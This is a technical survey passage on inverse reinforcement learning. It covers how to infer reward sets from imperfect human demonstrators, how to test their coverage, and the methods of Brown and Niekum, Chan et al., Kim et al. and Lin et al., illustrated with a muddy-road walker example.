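"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. The observer could try to find the true pair by choosing the simplest one, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. But three other explanations are always available. In the first, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to take the actions she takes.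 In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid them. In the third, she wants nothing and follows her policy by rote.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is about as simple as the policy itself, since a program for the policy needs only a short addition to describe the pair. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy, so a short description of the pair would also give a short description of the policy. The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. The true explanation has to specify both what the person wants and how she falls short of it, so it may well be longer.

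Only the prior can distinguish between pairs of planner and reward that produce the same behaviour, and a prior that favours simplicity gives a reward and its opposite similar weight. A walker who takes the dry road every morning could have a penalty above 1.5 and a planner that picks the better road, or a penalty below 1.5 and a planner that picks the worse one, so every penalty from 0 to 10 is possible.

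The argument shows that simplicity alone is not enough, but observers usually also know something about how people choose. For example, they know that few people reliably choose what they like least. Psychologists have also measured particular biases, and an observer can build these into the planner, as Evans and others (2016) did with hyperbolic discounting. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others (2019) tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. They also report that Chan and others (2021) found that if the observer knows how a person is irrational, her behaviour can reveal more about the reward than an optimal person's would. The walkers are a simple example, since only the one who slips at a known rate reveals how much she minds the mud.

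The extra assumption can also be much weaker than a full demonstrator model. Assuming only that a walker takes the better road on more than half of mornings is enough to exclude the anti-rational planner. For both of the original walkers, enough mornings then give the wide set of 1.5 to 10, which contains the true penalty of 2. But even this assumption is wrong for the walker who does not know that the short road is muddy. She takes it most mornings, so the observer reports a penalty between 0 and 1.5. Another way to widen a set is to allow the demonstrator to lose up to a stated amount of return.

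## Experiments that check the inferred set against the true reward

Experimenters can check an inferred set only if they know the true reward, so the simplest approach is to choose it themselves. They usually pick a reward function, compute how a demonstrator with that reward would behave, record some demonstrations and run the inference on them. They then compare the output with the chosen reward to see whether the inference worked. Because this happens in simulation, they can repeat it for hundreds of rewards and environments.

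Some researchers measure coverage, which is how often the reported set contains the true reward. Others measure estimation error, the distance between the true reward and a single estimate of it. Others compute an upper bound on how much return a policy loses and count how often that bound holds under the true reward.

These scores can disagree. An optimal walker with a mud penalty of $w = 1.6$ always takes the dry road, and the credible region of 1.925 to 10 never contains her penalty. But a robot that copies her loses nothing under the true penalty or any penalty in that region, so a loss bound of zero is correct even though coverage is zero. The region can also contain the true penalty when the loss bound is wrong. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker has $w = 9.8$ and $\beta = 1$, and the observer sees one dry choice. The 95% region, 1.69 to 10, contains her penalty, but a robot that takes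 the muddy road loses 16.6 per trip, which is more than the posterior's 95% upper bound of 16.2.

Estimation error can also be small when coverage is very poor. The observer who assumed twice the walker's real $\beta$ estimated a penalty only 0.25 from the true value, but the 95% intervals almost always missed the true value.

Bajgar and colleagues measured coverage directly when they compared ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL. The experiments below mostly measure loss or estimation error, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage.

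### Bounding what a policy loses

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that already has a policy $\pi$, perhaps one it learned from the demonstrations. They want an upper bound on its suboptimality gap, the return that the policy loses under a reward $R$ compared with the best policy for that reward:

$$L(\pi,R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R.$$

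Doubling the reward doubles the loss, so the bound means nothing until the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s)$, and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They then compute the bound as follows:

1. Sample $N$ rewards from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the weights at this fixed size.
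2. For each sampled reward, compute the return of the best policy and subtract the return of $\pi$.
3. Sort the $N$ losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position $k$, where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $1-\delta$:

$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil.$$

The bound is meant to cover the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss is no larger than this quantile with 95% posterior probability. Someone worried about rare, severe losses would choose a higher $\alpha$, such as 0.99.

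The number $\delta$ is needed because the robot has only a sample from the posterior. The number of sampled losses below the true quantile varies between runs, with mean $N\alpha$ and variance $N\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The loss in position $N\alpha$ therefore falls short of the true quantile about half the time. Choosing a loss far enough up the list raises the chance of reaching the quantile to about $1-\delta$.

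In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th reward from the rest, which leaves about 495. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula selects the 478th smallest loss, whereas a plain estimate of the quantile would be the 471st. With $\alpha = 0.99$, it selects the 494th, which is the second largest. Ten times as many samples would shrink the margin due to $\delta$ from 1.6% of the list to about 0.5%, but with $\alpha = 0.95$ the bound would still exclude the worst 5% of the posterior.

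The "95% confidence" in this method refers to fresh draws from the posterior with the demonstrations held fixed, so it isn't coverage. If the demonstrator model is wrong, extra samples estimate a quantile of the wrong distribution more precisely.

### Results in the grids

For comparison, Brown and Niekum derived a worst-case bound that needs no posterior. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted amount of each feature that a policy $\pi$ collects, and let $\mu_E$ be the same for the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy's loss under reward weights $\theta$ is $\theta\cdot(\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so the loss is largest when all the weight is on the feature where the two policies differ most, and it can't exceed that difference. This feature-count bound covers every reward that meets the constraint on the weights, including rewards that the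 demonstrations make very unlikely.

The test used 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random for each grid and generated optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. They set $\beta$, which they write as $c$, to 100, and evaluated the policy that was best for the most probable reward. The feature-count bound held in every grid. The quantile bounds were much tighter, held in nearly every grid, and settled after a few demonstrations.

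They repeated the experiment with a policy from Abbeel and Ng's Projection algorithm, which tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts. This let them compare their bound with an earlier one by Syed and Schapire, which bounds the loss using a limit on how far the observed feature counts can differ from their expected values. The table gives the average bounds.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids where it held |
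|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile bound, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Quantile bound, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, because the rewards of two terrains differ by at most 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Syed and Schapire's bound is therefore valid but uninformative even after nine demonstrations. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to 0.94, which the quantile bound reached with one.

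The 98% figure is a weak test of the method's assumptions because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. With a matching prior and a nearly correct demonstrator model, a 0.95-quantile should exceed the true loss at least 95% of the time on average, for the same reason that credible regions have the right average coverage. The result shows that the sampler works and that the bound is tight enough to use, but not that the bound holds for a demonstrator whose reward is unusual under the prior.

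Brown and Niekum also tested the bounds on policies they had deliberately made worse by switching the optimal policy to a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, every bound except the 0.99-quantile became less reliable as the policy got worse. Even the feature-count bound can fail, because the observer estimates $\mu_E$ from the demonstrations. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time when the policy chose a wrong action in over three-quarters of the cells. The exact guarantee matters most for bad policies, since a bound on a nearly perfect policy is hard to violate.

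### Noise and the choice of β

The results change when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise, then varied the $\beta$ that the observer assumed. Raising $\beta$ tightened the bound. For $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bound was still highly accurate and beat the feature-count bound. At $\beta = 50$, it often underestimated the true loss.

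A rough calculation shows why. With four actions, one of them optimal, this demonstrator chooses the best action 17 times as often as any particular alternative. For an alternative that is worse by 0.1, a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 50$ predicts 148 times as often. The observer therefore sees more slips than the model can explain and adjusts the reward so that some of them look deliberate. Brown and Niekum describe this as overfitting to the noise and suggest that future work estimate $\beta$ from the demonstrations.

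Their removal of duplicate state-action pairs may also have contributed. They did this because they found that very frequent pairs can dominate the likelihood. Removing duplicates merely makes the posterior more cautious if the demonstrator is optimal, but if she is noisy, it gives a single slip the same weight as a correct choice she repeats many times. If an observer treated 90 dry and 10 muddy mornings this way, the walker's data would shrink to one of each, and the most probable penalty would fall from 2.6 to 1.5.

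### Ranking drivers without a true reward

Brown and Niekum's driving experiment tests whether the bounds rank three policies sensibly. It cannot test whether a bound holds, because it has no true reward. A car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The observer sees one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changes lanes at random but never hits a car or leaves the road. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

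| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Quantile bound, $\alpha = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe driver last. Cars spend far more time in lanes than in collisions, so the largest difference from the demonstration comes from the safe driver's preference for the right lane. The posterior uses the choices themselves. A driver who didn't care about collisions would be unlikely to move out of the way of cars repeatedly, so rewards that ignore collisions get little probability.

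### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute the quantile bound on a robot's loss separately for each state. The robot requests a demonstration at the state with the highest bound and stops asking when the bound is below a threshold in every state. In simulated grids with 48 features, this reduced the true loss faster than requesting demonstrations at random states.

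Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the decision to stop was right. A threshold in raw units of reward is hard to interpret, so they divide the loss by what a random policy would lose:

$$\frac{V^*_R - V^\pi_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{rand}}_R}.$$

The ratio is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy that acts at random. After each demonstration, the robot recomputes the posterior, takes the best policy for the most probable reward, and stops if the 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-quantile of this ratio is at or below a threshold.

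Stopping as soon as the posterior gives at least 95% probability to a loss under the threshold keeps the error rate, averaged over a correct prior, at or below 5%, because the posterior gives that probability whichever demonstrations lead to the stop. In general, stopping at the first good test result usually inflates the error rate, and even here the error rate for a particular reward can exceed 5%.

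Trinh and colleagues ran the rule with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in four simulated environments: a gridworld, a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot that has to steer around lava. A stop was correct if the true loss was within the threshold. They counted stopping too early and failing to stop in time as errors, and combined the counts into an F1 score, which is 1 only if there are no errors of either kind:

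$$F_1 = \frac{\text{correct stops}}{\text{correct stops} + \tfrac12(\text{early stops} + \text{missed stops})}.$$

In the gridworld and driving tasks, the score was close to 1.00 at every threshold. Trinh and colleagues compared the rule with two simpler stopping rules. Stopping when the learned policy no longer changes was significantly less accurate, since a policy may stay the same because the demonstrations are repetitive. Holding back some demonstrations and stopping when the policy reproduces them was about as accurate but needed more demonstrations. Older theoretical bounds would have required 64,963 or 146,166 demonstrations to guarantee a loss no more than half that of a random policy.

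Stopping too early is a more serious safety error than excessive caution, but the F1 score weights them equally. When Trinh and colleagues added bad demonstrations, the rate of false stops stayed below 5% until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% were. False stops increased faster than overall errors, so a robot taught with bad demonstrations fails mostly by stopping too early.

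They also tried a rule that stops once the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by a stated percentage. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the rule's F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.95 when it was 60%. In most of the errors, the robot failed to stop when it should have, because a cautious lower bound on the improvement takes longer to exceed a high threshold. With either rule, letting the robot choose where to request the next demonstration reduced the number of states it needed by about 13%.

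### Simulated biases

The noisy demonstrators in the experiments so far made random mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated systematic mistakes by changing one part of how a rational agent calculates the value of its options. Some demonstrators plan only a few steps ahead. Others overestimate the chance of good outcomes, believe they control random events, give losses more weight than gains, or care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total.

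Chan and colleagues ran their main test on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. With so few candidates, they could compute the posterior exactly, so approximation error could not affect the result. They scored the posterior by log loss, $-\log P(R^*|D)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and lower is better. An observer who ignores the demonstrations and keeps a uniform prior scores $\log 64$, about 4.16.

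Treating biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$ made the inference much worse, in some cases worse than keeping the prior. For example, in one gridworld, a demonstrator with a short planning horizon walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the distant one. The observer assumes she compared the two and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

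We can't infer coverage from a high average log loss. A 95% region built from the most probable rewards includes every reward with more than 5% probability, which corresponds to a log loss below 3.0. But a few demonstrations that leave the observer nearly certain of a wrong reward can push the average above 4.16, the log loss of a uniform prior over 64 candidates, even if the region usually contains the true reward. The result is still strong evidence against narrow credible regions under a wrong model, since a uniform prior rules out no rewards.

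An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results support adding rough psychological knowledge to the demonstrator model. They are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about slightly wrong discount factors, because the theorem concerns the worst pair among all reward functions and the experiment used only 64 reward functions.

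When the learner modelled the bias correctly, every type of bias except the exaggerated response to losses and gains had some setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the log loss was 0.69 for a driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.383 for one who planned seven, compared with 1.386 for the prior alone. The drivers who planned further ahead behaved similarly under all four rewards, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward they had.

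The same simulation shows how far estimation error and policy loss can diverge. Chan and colleagues also computed a single best-fitting reward for each driver and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the true reward, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Driver's planning horizon | Cosine with the true reward | Return from optimising the estimate (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|
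| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The estimate from the seven-step driver points in a very different direction from the true reward but still earns 86% of the best return. The almost perfect estimate from the three-step driver earns less than the less accurate one from the five-step driver. Ranking the estimates by driving performance would therefore give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

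### Options the demonstrator never considered

Demonstrators can also choose well from fewer options than the observer assumes they have. Suppose a walker with $w = 8$ has never noticed the dry road. She takes the muddy road every morning because she thinks it is the only one, so her choice is no evidence of her penalty. An observer who assumes she knows both roads concludes $w$ is at most 1.5.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested five versions of this error, with 24 cases of each. In four gridworlds with patches of lava, they gave the simulated person one list of possible demonstrations and the robot a different one. The person always chose the best demonstration on her own list, and the robot updated its posterior as if she had chosen from the robot's list. The researchers measured how much the wrong list changed the spread of the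 posterior, and how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

The median loss was zero for all five kinds of mismatch, since the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter the best policy. Some losses were large, though. They were by far the largest when each list had options the other lacked and the best option was only on the robot's list. The robot then assumes the person considered this option and turned it down, and at worst it infers nearly the opposite of her reward. The largest losses in this case were about ten times those from the two most similar kinds of mismatch.

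The posterior tended to be too narrow when the robot's list left out some of the person's options, and too wide when it included extra ones. But an extra option can also make the observer overconfident, as it did with the walker who never noticed the dry road.

Some mismatches between the person's list of options and the list the robot assumes are harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove this for cases where the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. If a mismatch does harm, swapping the two lists does an equal amount of good. Harm and good are measured against a robot that has the right list. That robot may also be mistaken about the reward, so a wrong list can help.

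In a further gridworld, the person had a more realistic bias. She considered only paths that end at the goal, although the best path avoided the lava by staying away from the goal. She therefore demonstrated a long path through some lava, and the robot inferred that she didn't mind lava very much. The entropy of its posterior was 0.614 higher than with the right list of paths, but its policy still lost 0.666 in return, so a wider posterior does not protect the robot if the extra width covers the wrong rewards.

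### As the human model improves

Chan and colleagues compared correct and incorrect models of the demonstrator. Hong and colleagues proved theorems for a worst case and a favourable case, and gradually varied the size of the model's error to see which case their simulations resembled. In three small gridworlds, the unknown reward was the value of reaching a distant goal instead of a nearer, less valuable waypoint. The demonstrator underestimated either the chance of slipping or the importance of later rewards. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrator's long-run behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so any error in the inferred reward came from the wrong model.

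The reward error rose with the KL divergence between the real and predicted behaviour, but less than proportionally. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about slipping distorted the reward more in one gridworld than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a lunar lander game, where the unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators misjudged the effect of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. None of these natural biases produced the sudden failures that the adversarial theorem allows. But all the rewards had only one unknown parameter, and Hong and colleagues deliberately set aside the ambiguity that makes feasible sets large.

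These results also do not imply good coverage. Each dataset in the lander experiments had 10,000 observations, which would make a credible region very narrow. The true reward could easily lie outside it even if the inferred reward were accurate enough for landing.

Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. This policy served as the demonstrator, and the observer's model of the demonstrator was a mixture of near-optimal flying and the same policy. The reward error fell steadily as the policy's share of the mixture increased.

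This shows that a realistic pattern of human mistakes doesn't break the favourable relationship, but not that an observer could find a good enough model. The imitation serves as both the human and the endpoint of the scale, so the model becomes exactly right by construction. Hong and colleagues could build the imitation because they knew from the game where each pilot was trying to land.

### Why recorded human behaviour cannot test coverage

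Outside such games, nobody can look up a person's true reward. Chan and colleagues point out that to collect pairs of behaviours and true rewards, an experimenter would first have to infer the rewards from what people do or report, which requires assumptions about their biases. If those assumptions are wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, and an inference method with the same mistaken assumptions would appear to pass the test.

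Assigning people a reward avoids some of these problems. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 participants to teach a simulated robot. Participants received the reward as a list of numbers in a gridworld and wrote their own in a driving task. With a loss threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after receiving demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states and 25% of the driving task's. Participants rated its policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5. They rated the policies from two simpler stopping rules between 3.00 and 4.00, but the differences were not statistically significant.

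On average, 14% of the gridworld demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones were suboptimal under the stated reward. In the driving task, people had just written that reward themselves. They may have made mistakes, or the numbers they wrote may not have captured what they wanted. An experimenter can't tell which from the recordings, and so can't tell whether a set that excludes the written reward also excludes the true one.

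Brown and colleagues drove their simulated car by keyboard and specified no reward, so they could not show that the robot's bounds were correct. They could show that its queries were about increasingly unusual situations as it received more driving demonstrations.

With ordinary recordings, researchers can infer a reward from some of the behaviour and test how well it predicts the rest. If the walker always takes the dry road, penalties of 1.6 and 8 predict her route the next morning equally well, as does a reward that merely records her habits. Good predictions therefore can't show that a reported set contains her true penalty.

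Testing the reward in a new environment is more demanding. At the fork where the muddy road is better for penalties below 5, an observer who reported a set of 6 to 10 would expect her to avoid the mud. If she takes the muddy road, the set or the assumption that she chooses optimally must be wrong. If the observer had reported 1.5 to 10, either choice would fit, so the test could not have failed.

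## Reward sets that allow for an imperfect demonstrator

An observer cannot tell from recorded behaviour whether a set contains a person's true reward, so any guarantee depends on an assumption about how she makes mistakes. The observer can assume a bound on how much return she loses, calibrate the set on held-out decisions, correct the width of the posterior, or add unknowns to the demonstrator model.

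The main test case is again the Boltzmann-rational walker with $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, who takes the dry road on 73% of mornings.

### Declaring how much the demonstrator loses

Kim and colleagues require an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on the suboptimality gap of each demonstrator $k$. For each demonstrator, they keep every reward under which the gap is at most $\epsilon_k$, then intersect these sets over all demonstrators. They assume nothing about which mistakes a demonstrator makes or why.

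Membership in the joint set is the same linear program as for an optimal demonstrator, except that the equation for $v$ becomes one inequality for each demonstrator, with occupancy measure $d_k$:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) - \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \le \epsilon_k\ \text{ for all } k.$$

Each demonstrator now has to come within $\epsilon_k$ of the upper bound $v$ instead of attaining it. A single $v$ is enough for all demonstrators because the smallest upper bound equals the best return, which depends on the reward and not on the demonstrator. The limits $\epsilon_k$ assume rewards that sum to one, so they have to change in proportion if the rewards are on another scale.

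The walker takes the muddy road on 27% of mornings, so if $w$ is above 1.5, she loses $0.27(2w-3)$ per trip on average. If $w$ is below 1.5, the muddy road is better and she loses $0.73(3-2w)$. The true value of $w$ is 2, which makes her real loss 0.27, so the set contains the true value exactly when $\epsilon$ is at least 0.27. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the set for $w$ is about 1.29 to 2.06. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it narrows to about 1.36 to 1.87 and excludes the true value.

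Kim and colleagues assume in their theorems that the declared limits exclude no reward in the target set, which they note is equivalent to the target set lying inside the joint feasible set. If the target is the true reward, this assumption is the coverage claim itself, so the theorems give no independent reason to believe that claim.

The observer also cannot work out a safe limit on the walker's loss from her behaviour, because the loss depends on the unknown $w$. If $w$ were 10, she would lose 4.6 per trip by making the same choices. A limit that is valid for every possible $w$ therefore has to be about 4.6, and with that limit the set is the whole interval from 0 to 10. The limit has to come from other evidence, such as her scores on similar tasks.

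When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This may find a useful reward, but the constant reward always fits, so the set never becomes empty and the analyst can't rely on emptiness to detect limits that are too small. If the walker's observer lowers $\epsilon$ to zero, $w = 1.5$ still fits.

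The theorems take $d_k$ as known, so sampling error is a separate risk. In about one in five samples of 100 mornings, the walker takes the muddy road more than 30 times, and a limit of 0.3 then excludes $w = 2$. With 1,000 mornings, the limit excludes $w = 2$ about 1% of the time. The observer can allow for sampling error by computing a confidence interval for the share of dry mornings and keeping every reward that fits at least one value in it.

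### What several imperfect demonstrators can settle

Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the joint set exactly when her limit is smaller than the largest loss she would have under any reward still in the set. For an optimal demonstrator, visiting one new state-action pair is enough. For an imperfect one, it is enough if

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of her time that the new one spends elsewhere. If earlier demonstrators visited 400 pairs and she spends half her time on others, her limit has to be below 0.00125. The figure is so small because the rewards of all pairs have to sum to one.

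Suppose a second walker with the same tastes takes the dry road on 95% of mornings, also with a limit of 0.3. Her set is 1.34 to 4.5, so the intersection is 1.34 to 2.06. The lower end comes from the more careful walker. The upper end comes from the careless one, whose frequent trips through the mud would exceed the limit if the penalty were larger. The analyst can also add known differences in performance as linear constraints. If the careful walker earns at least 0.2 more per trip than the other, $w$ must be at least 1.96, and the set shrinks to 1.96 to 2.06.

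Kim and colleagues also ask how close the joint set comes to the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator whom nobody has observed. They measure the gap as the largest loss that her occupancy measure $d^*$ has under any reward in the joint set. For the first walker's set of 1.29 to 2.06, the gap is 0.41, because always taking the dry road would lose 0.41 per trip if $w$ were 1.29.

The gap is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal:

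$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where $d$ is a weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and $\epsilon$ is the same average of their limits. Under any reward in the set, the mixture loses at most $\epsilon$. Replacing $d$ by $d^*$ changes the return by at most $\|d-d^*\|_1$, because no reward entry exceeds 1. An analyst who adds a safety margin to every limit protects coverage, but adds the same margin to this bound.

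Another theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator or mixture. Take any reward $\tilde R$ under which $d^*$ loses more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a reward $R'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose loss under $R'$ is within $\delta$ of her limit without exceeding it. Suppose also that $\tilde R$ favours $d^*$ over her by more than $R'$ does. Writing $L$ for the loss,

$$L(\tilde R,d_k) = L(\tilde R,d^*) + (\tilde R-R')\cdot(d^*-d_k) + L(R',d_k) \;>\; \delta + 0 + (\epsilon_k-\delta) = \epsilon_k.$$

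So $\tilde R$ violates her limit and is excluded. If the analyst can find such an $R'$ and such a demonstrator for every $\tilde R$ of this kind, the gap is at most $\delta$.

Adding a hill road to the fork shows how a bad demonstrator can do this. A walker always takes the muddy road, and her declared limit is 1, exactly what she loses relative to the dry road when $w = 2$. If the reward has $w = 2$ and the hill road beats the dry one by 0.5, she would lose 1.5, so the observer can discard that reward although she has never taken either of the other roads. If $w$ were 1.6 and the hill road still beat the dry one by 0.5, the dry road would beat the muddy one by only 0.2, so she would lose 0.7 and the reward would stay. Excluding it takes a different demonstrator, which is why the theorem requires broad coverage.

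*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an easier case, in which one expert is optimal and each of the others has a known limit $\xi_i$ on her loss. Each limit applies from every starting state, whereas Kim and colleagues limit only the average loss over the starting distribution. The optimal expert gives the usual formula, with free penalties on the actions she never takes. For each other expert, $\xi_i$ then caps the discounted total of the penalties she incurs. Such an expert narrows the reward set only if she takes actions that the optimal expert avoids and still performs nearly as well.

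At the fork, data from an optimal walker alone allow penalties from 1.5 to 10. Adding data from the 73% walker, with a limit of 0.3, narrows the range to 1.5 to 2.06. Her data alone allow 1.29 to 2.06, but the optimal walker's data exclude every penalty below 1.5. The upper end still depends entirely on the declared limit, and a limit of 0.2 would again exclude the true value.

### Tests of declared limits

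Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20-by-20 gridworld with 20 portals. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans as if it weren't there. In one series, demonstrator $k$ knows $k$ portals, so the last demonstrator is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. Kim and colleagues selected the reward from the joint set that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy, and scored it by how much the truly optimal policy loses under it. The table gives averages over 20 maps.

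| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method pools all the demonstrations into one likelihood, so a mistake that many people share looks like a preference. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen even when one demonstrator is almost optimal and has a tight limit. In their example, the other demonstrators always choose the worse action, and there are enough of them to outweigh her. These demonstrators don't affect the intersection, because their declared limit is so loose that it excludes no rewards. A similar result holds for methods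 that learn from rankings of demonstrations.

These scores are evidence about the selected reward, not about coverage. A constant reward would score zero, the best possible score, although the selection rule is designed to avoid it. The limits were also loose, because every demonstrator had $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no policy can lose more than 0.1 under a reward with no entry above 0.1. With 400 cells and five actions, the average entry is 0.0005, so the set contained a very wide range of rewards that no demonstration could have excluded.

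Kim and colleagues also propose removing uninformative rewards by requiring a positive penalty on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited. With imperfect demonstrators, this requirement can exclude the true reward if all of them overlooked the best action.

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions that need a chain of tool calls. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder instead of using the others. The model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The average was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy. Here the limits enter as penalties during training, so the output is one scoring function rather than a set whose coverage could be checked.

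### Calibrating a set on the next decision

Declared limits would be unnecessary if the data could set the size of the set. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, do this for people who each solve an optimisation problem, such as drivers choosing a route. Each driver minimises cost according to her own perception $\hat\theta$ of the road network, which is a noisy version of the true costs $\theta^*$. Doubling every cost leaves the best route the same, so Lin and colleagues compare parameter vectors by the angle between them. They construct the set as follows:

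1. Split the recorded decisions into a training set and a validation set of $N$ decisions.
2. Fit a single estimate $\bar\theta$ to the training set, by any method.
3. For each validation decision, consider all the parameter vectors that make it optimal, and record the angle between $\bar\theta$ and the closest one.
4. Sort the $N$ angles from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil\gamma(N+1)\rceil$, where $\gamma$ is the chosen level.
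5. Report every vector of length 1 within that angle of $\bar\theta$.

With 99 validation decisions and a level of 95%, the set extends to the 95th smallest angle. If drivers and trips are independent draws from one population, the next decision's angle is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Therefore, with probability at least $\gamma$, the set contains a parameter vector that makes the next decision optimal. This holds for any distribution of perceptions and any sample size large enough to allow the chosen level, provided that every decision is optimal for some parameters.

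But such a set need not contain the true parameters. Suppose the observer follows the same steps at the fork, measuring distance in $w$ instead of angles, and the estimate is 1.4. A muddy choice is optimal for every $w$ up to 1.5, so its distance from the estimate is 0. A dry choice is optimal from 1.5 upward, so its distance is 0.1. At the 95% level, the reported set is almost certain to be 1.3 to 1.5. This set contains a penalty of 1.5, which explains either choice the walker might make next, but it does not contain 2.

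Step 3 causes this because it selects the explanation closest to the estimate, whether or not it is the person's own. Even if each decision revealed a driver's perception exactly, the set would be calibrated to the next driver's perception, which may differ from the true costs.

To say anything about the true costs, Lin and colleagues assume that the average perception is within $\sigma$ of $\theta^*$, and that any two unit vectors that explain the same decision are within $\eta$ of each other. If the set is wide enough to explain the next decision with certainty, then the recommended route, chosen for the worst case in the set, has an expected excess cost of at most

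$$(2-2\cos 2\alpha+\eta+\sigma)\,\mu^* + (\eta+\sigma)\,\mu_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle of the set, and $\mu^*$ and $\mu_{\text{rec}}$ measure how strongly the costs of the best and recommended routes respond to the parameters. Collecting more decisions of the same kind reduces neither the ambiguity of a single decision, which $\eta$ represents, nor systematic misperception, which $\sigma$ represents.

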